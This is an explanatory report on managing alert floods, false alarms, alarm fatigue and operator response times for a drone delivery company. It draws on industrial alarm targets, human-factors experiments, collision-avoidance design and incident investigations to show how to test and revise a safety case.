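Suppose an operator receives 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift, an average of one every ten minutes. Thirty of them arrive within ten minutes, when a radio mast fails and ten drones each report a lost link, an automatic hold and a shrinking battery reserve. The operator could not have kept up with this peak, which the average hides. The company should find the peak by sliding a ten-minute window along the record. Fixed ten-minute periods counted from the hour could split a flood from 10:05 to 10:15 into two smaller ones of 15 alerts each.

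*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports the same pattern at 37 operator consoles in refineries and chemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, but 24 of them had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. Only two consoles had no ten-minute period with more than 20 alarms, possibly because nothing went badly wrong there during the study. The sample also favoured well-run consoles, because these had the most data available.

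Many of the published targets for alarm rates in industrial plants come from a guide by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. The current edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The targets below are from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which combines EEMUA's figures with those of two standards bodies.

| Measure for each console | Target | Poor |
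|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. Few plants have met the recommended alarm rates. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 900 to 2,000 in different industries, and the recommended peak of 10 with actual peaks of 180 to 350.

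Research on response times gives some support to the limit of ten. Reising and Montgomery cite an estimate, based on videos of plant operators in simulator training, that responding to an alarm takes about 49 seconds on average. If operators should be busy at most 80% of the time, they can handle 0.8 × 600/49, or about ten, alarms in ten minutes. The delivery company can put its own handling time into the same formula. If its operators need 20 seconds per alert, the limit is 24. At 49 seconds each, the 30 alerts from the mast failure would take almost 25 minutes.

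The other targets transfer less well. The average of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an operator needing that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover, but a delivery flight may be over in ten minutes. Even two drone alerts can be too many if both need action within seconds. A limit of 1% of time in flood allows more than seven hours a month in a control room that runs around the clock, and every serious emergency could fall within those hours. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that the targets are for large plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to recalibrate them.

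### Why most alerts can be false

Even an operator with few alerts may find that hardly any are real. Suppose 5 of the company's 5,000 monthly flights meet a real hazard, such as an aircraft on a collision course. A detector raises an alert on 95% of those flights and a false alert on 2% of the others. Each month, it raises about 100 false alerts (2% of 4,995) and an average of 4.75 true ones (95% of 5). Only about 1 alert in 22 is therefore real, even though the detector classifies about 98% of flights correctly.

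The share of alerts that are real is the detector's precision:

precision = *hs* / [*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

Here *h* is the share of flights with a hazard, *s* is the share of hazards detected, and *f* is the share of harmless flights with a false alert. Precision therefore depends on how often flights meet hazards as well as on the detector. If 50 flights a month met a hazard instead of 5, the same detector's precision would rise from 4.5% to 32%. The hesitation alarm tested in simulation would be far less precise on ordinary deliveries, where hazards are rarer.

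The company could raise the detector's threshold or require a second sensor to agree. The table compares these options. For the higher threshold, it assumes that the detector's readings follow normal distributions with the same spread on harmless and hazardous flights. For the second sensor, it assumes that the sensor is as good as the first and misses hazards independently of it.

| Rule | True alerts a month | False alerts a month | Precision | Missed hazards a year |
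|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% | 3 |
| Higher threshold | 4.0 | 10 | 28% | 12 |
| Second sensor, with independent false alerts | 4.5 | 2 | 69% | 6 |
| Second sensor that shares half the false alerts | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 6 |

Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alerts but quadruples the missed hazards. Adding a second sensor results in fewer false alerts and fewer missed hazards than raising the threshold does, if the two sensors' false alerts have different causes. If sun glare triggers both sensors, for example, much of the benefit disappears.

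A detector that catches fewer hazards could still be safer if operators ignore some real alerts from one that gives more false alerts. The original detector catches 95% of hazards, and the one with the higher threshold catches 79%. If operators act on every alert from the higher-threshold detector but ignore more than about one in six real alerts from the original, they respond to more hazards with the higher threshold. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how false alerts change operators' behaviour.

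### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act when there is none. In the simplest theory, the two are independent, with false alerts reducing only compliance and missed hazards reducing only reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested this independence in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*.

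Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for camouflaged targets and watch gauges for system failures. Each pilot faced ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alerts, and another had alerts that were always right. A third group's aid gave three false alerts and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alert and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

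| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alerts | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of looking time on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alerts detected fewer than half as many failures as those with no aid. They took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots with no alert to prompt them, and then took about seven seconds longer to respond than the perfect-alert group. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at once when an alert did sound, but they spent more time watching the gauges during quiet periods. All four groups detected every failure when workload was low, so a company that tested its alerts only under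 those conditions would not see these problems.

The experiment was too small to settle whether false alerts also affect reliance, as it had about ten pilots in each group and only a few errors per aid. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One aid reported all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts. Another gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

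After a true alert, students with the false-alert aid took 1.7 seconds to respond, against 0.4 seconds for those with the aid that missed failures. The false-alert group also tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, even before any alert. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. False alerts had therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alert immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alerts damage their general trust in the aid more.

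In that experiment, 40 of the 72 alerts from the false-alert aid were real, a precision of 56%. The delivery company's original detector has a precision of 4.5%, so its operators would have much more reason to doubt it. But the students faced an alert in nearly every trial, while that detector would give the whole company three or four a day.

Evidence from real control rooms is more mixed. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to study 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. They often acted before the alert. The most likely explanation is that controllers watch the traffic continuously and use the alert as a backup. An operator with ten drones may have no other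 warning, so this result may not apply to them. It also does not cover extreme cases such as the West African control system in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false.

### Hospital evidence on alarm fatigue

Bonafide and colleagues observed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of clinical alarms needed no action, as did 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The more of these unnecessary alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next potentially critical alarm. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses may have responded more slowly because they were busier when there were more alarms.

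Bonafide's later research supports that doubt. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), exposure in the previous two hours to alarms that needed no action did not affect response time. Staffing mattered more, with nurses responding in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. They also responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms (1.2 minutes) than to others (10.4 minutes), which suggests that they were judging which alarms could wait.

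Johansson and colleagues also found only a small effect for the most serious alarms. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm one, and that rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For less serious alarms, fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second. However, confirming an alarm does not mean that staff helped the patient, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were real.

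A drone company should not copy these response times, because a nurse may have to walk to another room, while a drone operator sits in front of the alerts. Research on drones is closer to the task, but ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several drones and found no field studies with missions like those planned for real operations. Most participants in the studies had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other aviation experience. The company therefore has to measure the effect on its own operators. If it records the alert type and the number of drones along with each response time, it can check whether slow responses come from distrust of the alerts or from too much work.

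### Alerts in harmless encounters

Katz and colleagues explain that engineers judge collision-avoidance systems on how often they alert in encounters that pose no danger, as well as on the risk ratio. Engineers also count how often a system reverses its instructions, such as telling a pilot to climb and then to descend, because reversals can make pilots lose trust in the system.

Unnecessary alerts can reduce the safety benefit of a collision avoidance system. Suppose a system cuts the probability of a near mid-air collision to an eighth (a risk ratio of 0.125) when pilots always follow its instructions. If unnecessary alerts make pilots distrust the system and ignore one in five instructions when the danger is real, the ratio becomes 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.3. The system would then prevent 70% of near mid-air collisions instead of 87.5%. A drone that avoids traffic automatically has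 no pilot to lose trust, but each unnecessary manoeuvre still uses battery and may take it towards another aircraft.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, began to give many nuisance alerts as traffic grew denser. Its designers found this hard to correct because the software consists of many interacting rules, and changing one can have unexpected effects elsewhere. In its successor, ACAS X, engineers set the trade-off between alerts and collision risk explicitly. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to giving an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works out which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. For example, if the penalty were 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an instruction, the instruction would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

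When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the system may wait until it is clearer which will pass above the other, because an early instruction is more likely to be unnecessary or wrong. Engineers spent 15 months adjusting the penalties in the system's calculation and testing the results. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a record of every avoidance instruction, so regulators and researchers can find places where the alerts do not suit the traffic.

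### Reducing alerts without hiding hazards

Every method of reducing alerts carries some risk of hiding one that matters. The simplest method is to merge duplicates. If a drone reports a weak signal ten times in a minute, the operator can see one alert with a counter. But the software may also merge two different faults, such as adding a weak signal on the backup radio to the existing alert about the main radio. The company can check for this by searching the full log for merged alerts that came from different components or became more serious. The software should raise a new alert when a different component is affected or a value worsens.

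The company can also cut repeats by delaying an alert until the condition has lasted for some time. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of them, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time. Before adding a delay, the company should check how much warning time the delay would have left in real past events.

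Grouping alerts by cause would replace the 30 alerts from the failed mast with one that lists the ten affected drones. But if one of those drones had lost its link because of a broken antenna, the group alert would hide that. A drone that was not using the mast, or that stays disconnected after the mast recovers, probably has a separate fault. The software should check every drone in the group for both signs and issue a separate alert for any drone that shows either one.

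Ranking alerts by time left puts a conflict due in 20 seconds above a battery that will last another 12 minutes. Every alert stays visible, but those at the bottom can wait until little time remains, and a wrong estimate can put an urgent alert there from the start. The company can detect both problems by recording how much time was left when an operator opened each alert and comparing the estimates with what happened. Ranking also stops working if too many alerts are urgent. The IChemE Safety Centre's target is about 5% high-priority alarms, 15% medium and 80% low.

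With automatic handling, the aircraft starts responding to a problem before the operator does. Marchbank's *The unseen hand* describes a drone that responds to an engine failure by reducing its electrical load and heading back to base, which gives the operator time to think. However, the automatic response may depend on a human action that nobody takes. In August 2021, the ground workstation for a US Air Force Global Hawk drone locked up, and the aircraft was programmed to return to base. Its pilot did not cut the control link, which left the drone higher than it should have been, and it missed the runway and crashed. Exercises that combine the automatic response with the operator's procedure can expose such a mismatch. The company should also count every automatic response, as it does its other fallbacks.

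Better sensing is the only one of these methods that can reduce both false alerts and missed hazards. Drew and colleagues found that some false heart alarms occurred because the signal was weak in some electrode leads but clear in others, and recommended that monitors use all available leads. On a drone, the same approach can hide a hazard if two sensors that miss a cable outvote one that detects it. The company can look for such cases by logging every disagreement between sensors and reviewing a sample, and by flying test routes past known obstacles.

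A drone company can keep brief sensor faults off the operator's screen to reduce the number of alerts, but it needs an alert for any fault that leaves a hazard unmonitored. Alerts about sensor faults made up about 85% of the alarms in the Swedish hospitals, but such a fault can mean that monitoring has stopped. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, a noisy signal first produced a silent text message. If the noise continued, the monitor stopped checking for dangerous heart rhythms and sounded a warning.

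Operators also suppress alerts themselves. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of published research, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a safer method called shelving, in which an operator hides an alarm for a limited time before it returns automatically. The number of shelved alerts is a useful indicator because operators tend to shelve the ones they find least helpful.

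However the company reduces alerts, it should keep a record of every suppressed alert, with the time, the software version and the rule or person that suppressed it. It should also log the underlying measurement and compare it with a fixed level. Otherwise, making weak-signal alerts less sensitive would make the communications link appear to improve when only the alert setting had changed.

A complete record lets the company test a new rule before using it. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying proposed changes to the alarms of the past month or year to see how much they would reduce the load. The company should also check whether the rule would have suppressed an alert for any known hazard. At five hazards a month, a year's record contains about 57 that raised an alert. If the new rule would have kept all 57, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the new rule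 would suppress no more than about 5% of real alerts. This test leaves out hazards that nobody recognised, so the company should also review a random sample of the alerts that the new rule would remove.

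## Testing whether operators respond in time

Reducing the alert load gives operators a better chance of responding, but they may still respond too late. Many safety cases count a person as a barrier, claiming, for example, that "the operator will intervene if the drone fails to avoid another aircraft". The company should test this claim like any other, by measuring how often operators take the right action early enough.

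### A time budget for one alert

An operator has to notice an alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and send a command. The drone then has to complete its manoeuvre. ASSURE's A26 project on supervising several drones, which included the literature review mentioned earlier, divides the operator's part into similar stages: acquiring information, assessing it, deciding and executing. Timing each stage separately helps the company choose a remedy. For example, a louder alert may help an operator notice a problem sooner, but it won't help one who cannot decide whether to climb or descend.

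Suppose a drone raises an alert about a helicopter 40 seconds before the two aircraft will be closest.

| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The data reach the operator's screen | 3 s | 37 s |
| The operator notices the alert | 8 s | 29 s |
| The operator understands the situation and decides | 10 s | 19 s |
| The operator sends the command | 2 s | 17 s |
| The drone completes its manoeuvre | 15 s | 2 s |

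Without any delay, the manoeuvre ends 2 seconds before the closest approach. If an alert about another drone delays the operator's attention by 10 seconds, it ends 8 seconds after. At the closest approach, the drone has then been manoeuvring for only 7 of the 15 seconds it needs. If it accelerates sideways at a steady rate, it has covered (7/15)², or 22%, of the required distance, which is 13 metres if it needed to move 60.

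### Late responses and the slow tail

The data delay and the manoeuvre take 18 seconds, which leaves the operator 22. The operator's steps in the table add up to 20 seconds, but if those times are averages, many responses will be late. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 seconds for noticing and 4 seconds for deciding. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, their total has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and about a third of responses take longer than 22 seconds. For 95% of responses to be in time, the alert would have to come about 46 seconds before the closest approach. If tiredness slows both stages together, the times are not independent. The standard deviation could then be as high as 7 seconds, in which case the alert would have to come about 50 seconds before the closest approach.

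A display with a lower average response time can be more dangerous. Suppose that with one display every response takes between 18 and 21 seconds, while with another 90% take 12 seconds and 10% take 40. The second display has a lower average, 14.8 seconds, but one response in ten misses the 22-second limit by 18 seconds. The company should therefore track the share of responses that meet the limit.

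Responses can also fail in ways other than being late, so the company needs a definition for each outcome:

- **Late:** the operator chooses the right action, but the drone no longer has time to complete it.
- **Missed:** the operator takes no action although the situation requires one.
- **Wrong:** the action does not remove the danger or creates a new one, such as a command sent to the wrong drone.
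- **Unnecessary:** the operator acts when no action is needed.

Average response time leaves out alerts that operators missed, so it may improve if they stop responding to the hardest ones. The company should instead measure what share of the alerts that needed action got a correct response in time. Sometimes the drone avoids the danger automatically before the operator acts, so the company knows only that the operator would have taken at least that long. Discarding these cases would remove many of the slowest responses. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, can include them.

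### Supervising several drones at once

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues timed how quickly fifteen active-duty drone pilots responded to alerts in a NASA simulation. Each pilot flew three 40-minute scenarios, with one, three and five large drones. The pilots sent drones to circle over targets, worked through checklists and dealt with six staged conflicts with other aircraft per scenario. The control station showed full traffic information for only one drone at a time. The table gives the time from the alert to the first avoidance command.

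| | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert, drone on display | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Single alert, another drone | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two alerts at once, drone on display | – | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Two alerts at once, the other drone | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Conflicts in which the aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Extra time circling after a task was complete | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |

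The number of drones made little difference to how quickly pilots handled a single alert. But when two alerts came together, pilots usually dealt with the drone on display first and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, which would exceed the example company's limit of 22 seconds. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until it became more serious and the alert sounded again. Performance suffered most on tasks without an alert. No sound marked when a drone had circled for long enough, and with five drones, pilots left each one circling an average of three and a half minutes too long.

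The losses of separation are too few to rank the three conditions. By the rule of three, no losses in 86 conflicts is consistent with a true rate as high as 3.5%. That is above the 2.2% observed with five drones. Only one of the three losses came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilots avoided the other aircraft but turned back towards their route too soon. The company should therefore track each response until the drone is safely back on course.

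Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2023) built a model of a remote pilot, with its own awareness, decisions and delays, for simulations of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. They reported in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (2024) that, under some assumptions about the pilot, drones returning to course can veer back and forth without getting past each other. They recommend testing a broad range of assumptions, because an engineer who assumes one fixed response time could miss this problem.

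Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a simulated wildfire in which certified pilots each supervised four firefighting aircraft while listening to radio instructions. The pilots managed well overall, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places.

### Evidence from delivery drones

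*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied six of Wing's pilots in a setting much closer to the example company's. Each pilot supervised about 30 simulated drones for an hour and later an average of 76 for another hour. The drones delivered parcels by themselves, and the pilot's main decision was whether to pause further departures. The researchers staged encounters with crewed aircraft and a change to dangerous weather. Workload, measured with body sensors, was mostly within the normal range, occasionally below it and never above it. The pilots answered more than 92% of questions about the situation correctly.

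Adams and colleagues tested six pilots, too few to support their conclusion that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. Every pilot also supervised the larger fleet second, so practice may have offset any harm from the extra drones.

The weather test also gives less reassuring response times. Text on the screen changed, without an alert, to report conditions that required the pilot to pause operations. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused after two minutes, and three still had not after more than five. The pilots wrongly answered 7 of the 12 questions that depended on reacting to the weather. They were not overloaded, but only about 3% of their looks in that session went to the weather panel. They made fewer of these errors in the second session, probably because they had learned what to expect.

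The ASSURE A26 project provides weaker evidence because it had no human participants. The team dropped its planned human trials in 2021 and expanded its computer modelling instead. It simulated one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones, in 8,875 runs of normal operations and 11,700 runs with unexpected events such as a lost link. Workload rose with the number of drones and the number launched together, though most effects were small. Shift and break lengths had no significant effect. Passing an unexpected event to a specialist added less work than having the supervisor handle it, but the model treated the handover as immediate, whereas a real specialist would need time to understand the situation.

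Adams and colleagues used the same modelling software to predict their pilots' workload. They assumed that the work of monitoring *n* drones is proportional to 1 + 0.5 ln *n*, so going from 30 drones to 76 adds only about 17% to that work. Even so, the full model predicted average workloads of 78 and 92 on a scale where 60 means overload, while the sensors never showed overload. Researchers can use models like this to choose which factors to test, but not to establish that a real operator will respond in time.

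### Waiting for the operator's attention

Even a fast operator can respond late if other tasks come first. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled the radio calls of one pilot managing several air taxis. They took call lengths from a simulation with twelve licensed pilots. Calls averaged about 14 seconds regardless of the number of aircraft, but the average wait before a call could begin grew from 6 seconds with four aircraft to 17 with eight and 56 with twelve.

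In their model, the average wait depends on the average time per task, *s*, and the share of time the pilot is busy, *ρ*:

average wait = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

The wait grows steeply as *ρ* approaches 1. Suppose the delivery company's operators are busy 20% of the time and take an average of 20 seconds per task. The average wait is 5 seconds, and about 18% of alerts wait longer than the 2-second margin in the time budget. The model assumes that tasks arrive at random and that operators take them in order of arrival, so handling urgent alerts first would shorten their wait. It also assumes that operators switch between tasks instantly, so it underestimates the wait.

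An operator's workload depends only partly on the number of drones. Commercial UAV News reports that research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 identified communication demands as the main cause of changes in workload and performance. An operator may find it easier to supervise ten drones that rarely need a radio call than four that need one every few minutes.

### Vigilance, over-trust and sudden takeovers

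People become worse at detecting rare signals during a long watch. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher interviewed by Marchbank, warns that drone operators may be startled when a monotonous shift suddenly turns into an emergency. He suggests designing control rooms to counter sleepiness instead of fitting them with comfortable chairs and subdued lighting.

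Little is known about how much this affects drone delivery. ASSURE found a lack of studies on vigilance and boredom in this work, and the sessions with Wing's pilots lasted only an hour, so they don't show how people perform in the seventh hour of a shift. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which performance fell when people were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. An operator who is busy 20% of the time may therefore be bored for most of a shift and still be busy with another task when an urgent alert arrives.

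Over-trust means relying on automation more than its performance justifies. It develops easily, because someone who has watched thousands of flights avoid trouble has little reason to expect the next one to fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) reports that the car detected her six seconds before the crash but recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before it. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking in those circumstances and had not designed the system to alert the driver. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had rarely checked its drivers' behaviour.

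Uber relied on the driver as the last safeguard but did not have the system alert her when she needed to act. An alert 1.3 seconds before impact would probably have come too late even for an attentive driver. A warning at six seconds might have helped, but the system had not yet identified the object it had detected.

An operator who takes over without preparation also has to work out what the drone is doing. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on moral responsibility, shows how little time there may be. Participants watched 40-second videos of drone flights. After a sound announced a handover, they had ten seconds to take in the situation and up to seven more to choose one of six actions or reject them all. In the final trial, every action led to a crash. A company should look for such cases in its own records, since an operator who receives an alert when a crash can no longer be avoided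 has not failed to respond.

Operators can also focus on the wrong part of the screen. Drone pilots tend to concentrate on the camera feed, according to earlier eye-tracking research cited in *SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). Xu, Garcia and colleagues tested a headset display that switched between mission and safety information as conditions changed. In a simulated building inspection with 15 experienced drone users, the display reduced mental load without harming the inspection. Each user had only one drone, so the result may not apply to an operator with ten.

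### Ways to collect evidence

No single method can show both how operators perform in ordinary work and how they would perform in a rare emergency.

| Method | What it measures | Main bias | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine logs | Response times in real work | Emergencies are rare, and the log may not show when the operator noticed | Managers use the times to punish individuals |
| Simulator trials | Responses to rare or dangerous events | Participants expect trouble and try harder | The company treats good results as typical of an ordinary shift |
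| Unannounced test alerts | Responses during an ordinary shift | Operators learn to recognise the tests | A test distracts from a real hazard |
| Eye tracking | Where operators look, and when | Looking at an alert is not the same as understanding it | Constant surveillance at work |
| Interviews | What operators understood and intended | People forget, or explain events with hindsight | Fear of blame keeps operators silent |

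Suppose the safety case claims that operators respond correctly and in time to 99% of alerts that need action. By the rule of three, the company needs about 300 such alerts without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. With five real hazards a month, collecting them would take five years. Two test alerts a day would provide 300 in five months, but operators would see twelve tests for every real hazard and might assume that any alert was a test. The company could run fewer tests and accept a less precise result, or do most of its testing in a simulator.

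The software that sends test alerts should prevent test commands from reaching a real drone and cancel the test if a real alert arrives. Running tests only when operators have little to do is safer, but it provides little evidence of how they respond when busy. The software should also log the exact start of each test. In the study by Adams and colleagues, staff started the staged encounters by hand, and the start time of the second encounter had a standard deviation of nearly five minutes in one condition. The researchers had to find the actual times from screen recordings.

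Eye tracking can help show whether an operator was slow to notice or slow to decide, which a command log cannot do. But the eye tracker in that study lost data when pilots moved their heads quickly, and it overheated twice. The pilots also wore chest straps, armbands and microphones. In daily work, such equipment could reveal tiredness or illness, and operators might start glancing at a panel just so the tracker records it. A company can reduce these problems by using the equipment only with volunteers in trials and giving managers only group results.

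Interviews can explain delays that other methods only measure. Pilots told Monk and colleagues that they wanted more distinct sounds for simultaneous alerts and a display that switched automatically to the threatened drone. But self-reports are less reliable as measurements. Wing's pilots rated their workload as low when sensor readings were mostly in the normal range.

### When an operator saves a flight

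Suppose the detect-and-avoid function fails to react to a helicopter, but the operator sees the danger on a separate traffic display and orders the drone to descend. The company should record a failure for detect and avoid and a success for the operator. It should also record how many seconds remained, because a rescue with 2 seconds to spare is weaker evidence that operators are a reliable barrier than a rescue with 20.

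Counting only uncaught failures can hide a safety barrier that is getting worse. Suppose the detect-and-avoid function fails in 2% of 500 encounters in one year, and operators catch 8 of the 10 failures. The next year it fails in 4% of 500 encounters, but operators have improved and catch 18 of the 20 failures. Two failures go uncaught in both years, although the function now fails twice as often. If operators went back to catching 80% of failures, four would go uncaught.

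The operator is also a weaker barrier than such figures suggest if the operator and the automatic function depend on the same equipment. An operator who relies on the drone's alerts cannot respond to an aircraft that the drone's sensors have missed. A separate traffic display helps, but only with aircraft that appear on it. If the link is lost, the operator may be unable to send a command. The company should therefore measure the operators' success rate when the automatic function has failed, because their success rate across all alerts may be much higher.

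### Training, fewer drones or automatic responses

The time budget can be used to compare remedies. The table is based on the assumptions that training shortens the deciding stage from 10 seconds to 6, and that a drone with automatic avoidance starts its manoeuvre as soon as it detects the helicopter.

| Change | Margin with one alert | Margin if another alert delays the operator by 10 s |
|---|---|---|
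| No change | 2 s | −8 s |
| Better training | 6 s | −4 s |
| Five drones per operator instead of ten | 2 s | −8 s, but less often |
| Automatic avoidance | 25 s | 25 s |

Training is most useful when operators notice a problem but are slow to choose a response or choose the wrong one. ASSURE suggests that practice in recognising and evaluating critical situations may matter more than memorising extra facts. Training cannot keep someone alert through hours when nothing happens, or let a person attend to two emergencies at once.

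Giving each operator fewer drones makes simultaneous alerts less common. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could raise alerts together, while two groups of five form only 20 pairs in total. If alerts are independent, splitting ten drones between two operators would cut overlapping alerts for the same operator by more than half. A failed radio mast could still affect all five of an operator's drones at once. The company would also need twice as many operators, and each would have less to do, which could make boredom worse.

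Of these changes, only automatic avoidance leaves enough time when two alerts coincide. About 70% of the pilots interviewed by Monk and colleagues said they would be comfortable with it for threats requiring immediate action. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a control system for teams of aircraft, also argues for leaving time-critical movement to the aircraft while people set goals and limits, authorise actions and handle exceptions. The risk is then that the automatic function misses an aircraft or manoeuvres unnecessarily. The company therefore has to replace its claim about the operator with a claim about the automatic function, and monitor that function.

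Abraham and colleagues propose that a drone request human help when its vision software becomes unreliable, provided there is time for a person to answer. If several drones request help at once, the system would rank the requests, and the drones still waiting would act autonomously. The team has not yet fully implemented the idea. A company that adopted it would need a time limit for each kind of request and a safe default action for when the operator does not answer in time.

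## Investigating, acting and revising the safety case

When a count exceeds its trigger level or operators respond too late too often, the company has to decide whether to keep flying while it looks for the cause. It may have to decide within a few hours and with incomplete data, and the case for stopping can look weak if every drone has returned undamaged.

### From a trigger to a repair

The company should first preserve the data, because drones overwrite their memory and servers delete old logs. An investigator will need the raw logs, software versions, alert settings and operators' commands. The US rules in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* require an operator to keep all flight and maintenance records, along with internal reports and memoranda about the event, only when it must notify the NTSB of an accident or incident. A harmless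 lost link would not normally require notification, so the company needs its own rule for keeping the evidence.

An analyst then checks the measurement, because a new timeout, a clock error or a batch of missing logs can move an indicator. This check needs a deadline of perhaps a day, and the company should treat the trigger as real until the check is finished. Otherwise, people can use a suspected sensor fault as a reason to wait.

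The indicator's link to the safety case shows which claim is in doubt. In their proposal for monitoring low-speed automated vehicles in Britain, Perren and colleagues also ask, for each event, whether the safety case had identified the hazard, whether the company had accepted the risk without reducing it, and how much credit the safety arguments deserve for limiting the harm. If the hazard is missing from the safety case, adjusting a threshold will not be enough.

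The analyst also has to look for the same pattern across the fleet. In May 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, and others had hit objects partly blocking the lane. Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. Even if so, a falling overall rate does not show that a particular fault has gone. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without yielding.

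Some problems affect more than one company. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA told the industry to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. Perren and colleagues point out that several manufacturers may use the same driving software, so a flaw in one fleet may call for action in others.

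During the investigation, an interim restriction should cover every flight that the suspected causes could affect. The company can narrow it as it rules causes out. When the investigation ends, the company repairs the system, corrects the safety case, or does both. It can legitimately rewrite a claim without changing the drones if it recalculates the accident risk and shows that the old claim was stricter than safety required. If it raises the threshold only to match what the drones now do, it is formally accepting practical drift.

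### A scale of action

A company can avoid some arguments by agreeing on its responses in advance. The scale below would suit a small operator, although the deadlines are only suggestions.

| Level | Typical trigger | Action | Who decides, and by when | Evidence needed to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | A weak signal, with every limit intact | Weekly review of the affected flights | Safety analyst, within a week | A harmless explanation, or no recurrence over a period fixed in advance |
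| Restriction | A breached threshold, with the remaining barriers working | Limits on routes, hours, weather or drones per operator | Safety manager, within one working day | A known cause, and a repair tested in the conditions that caused the trouble |
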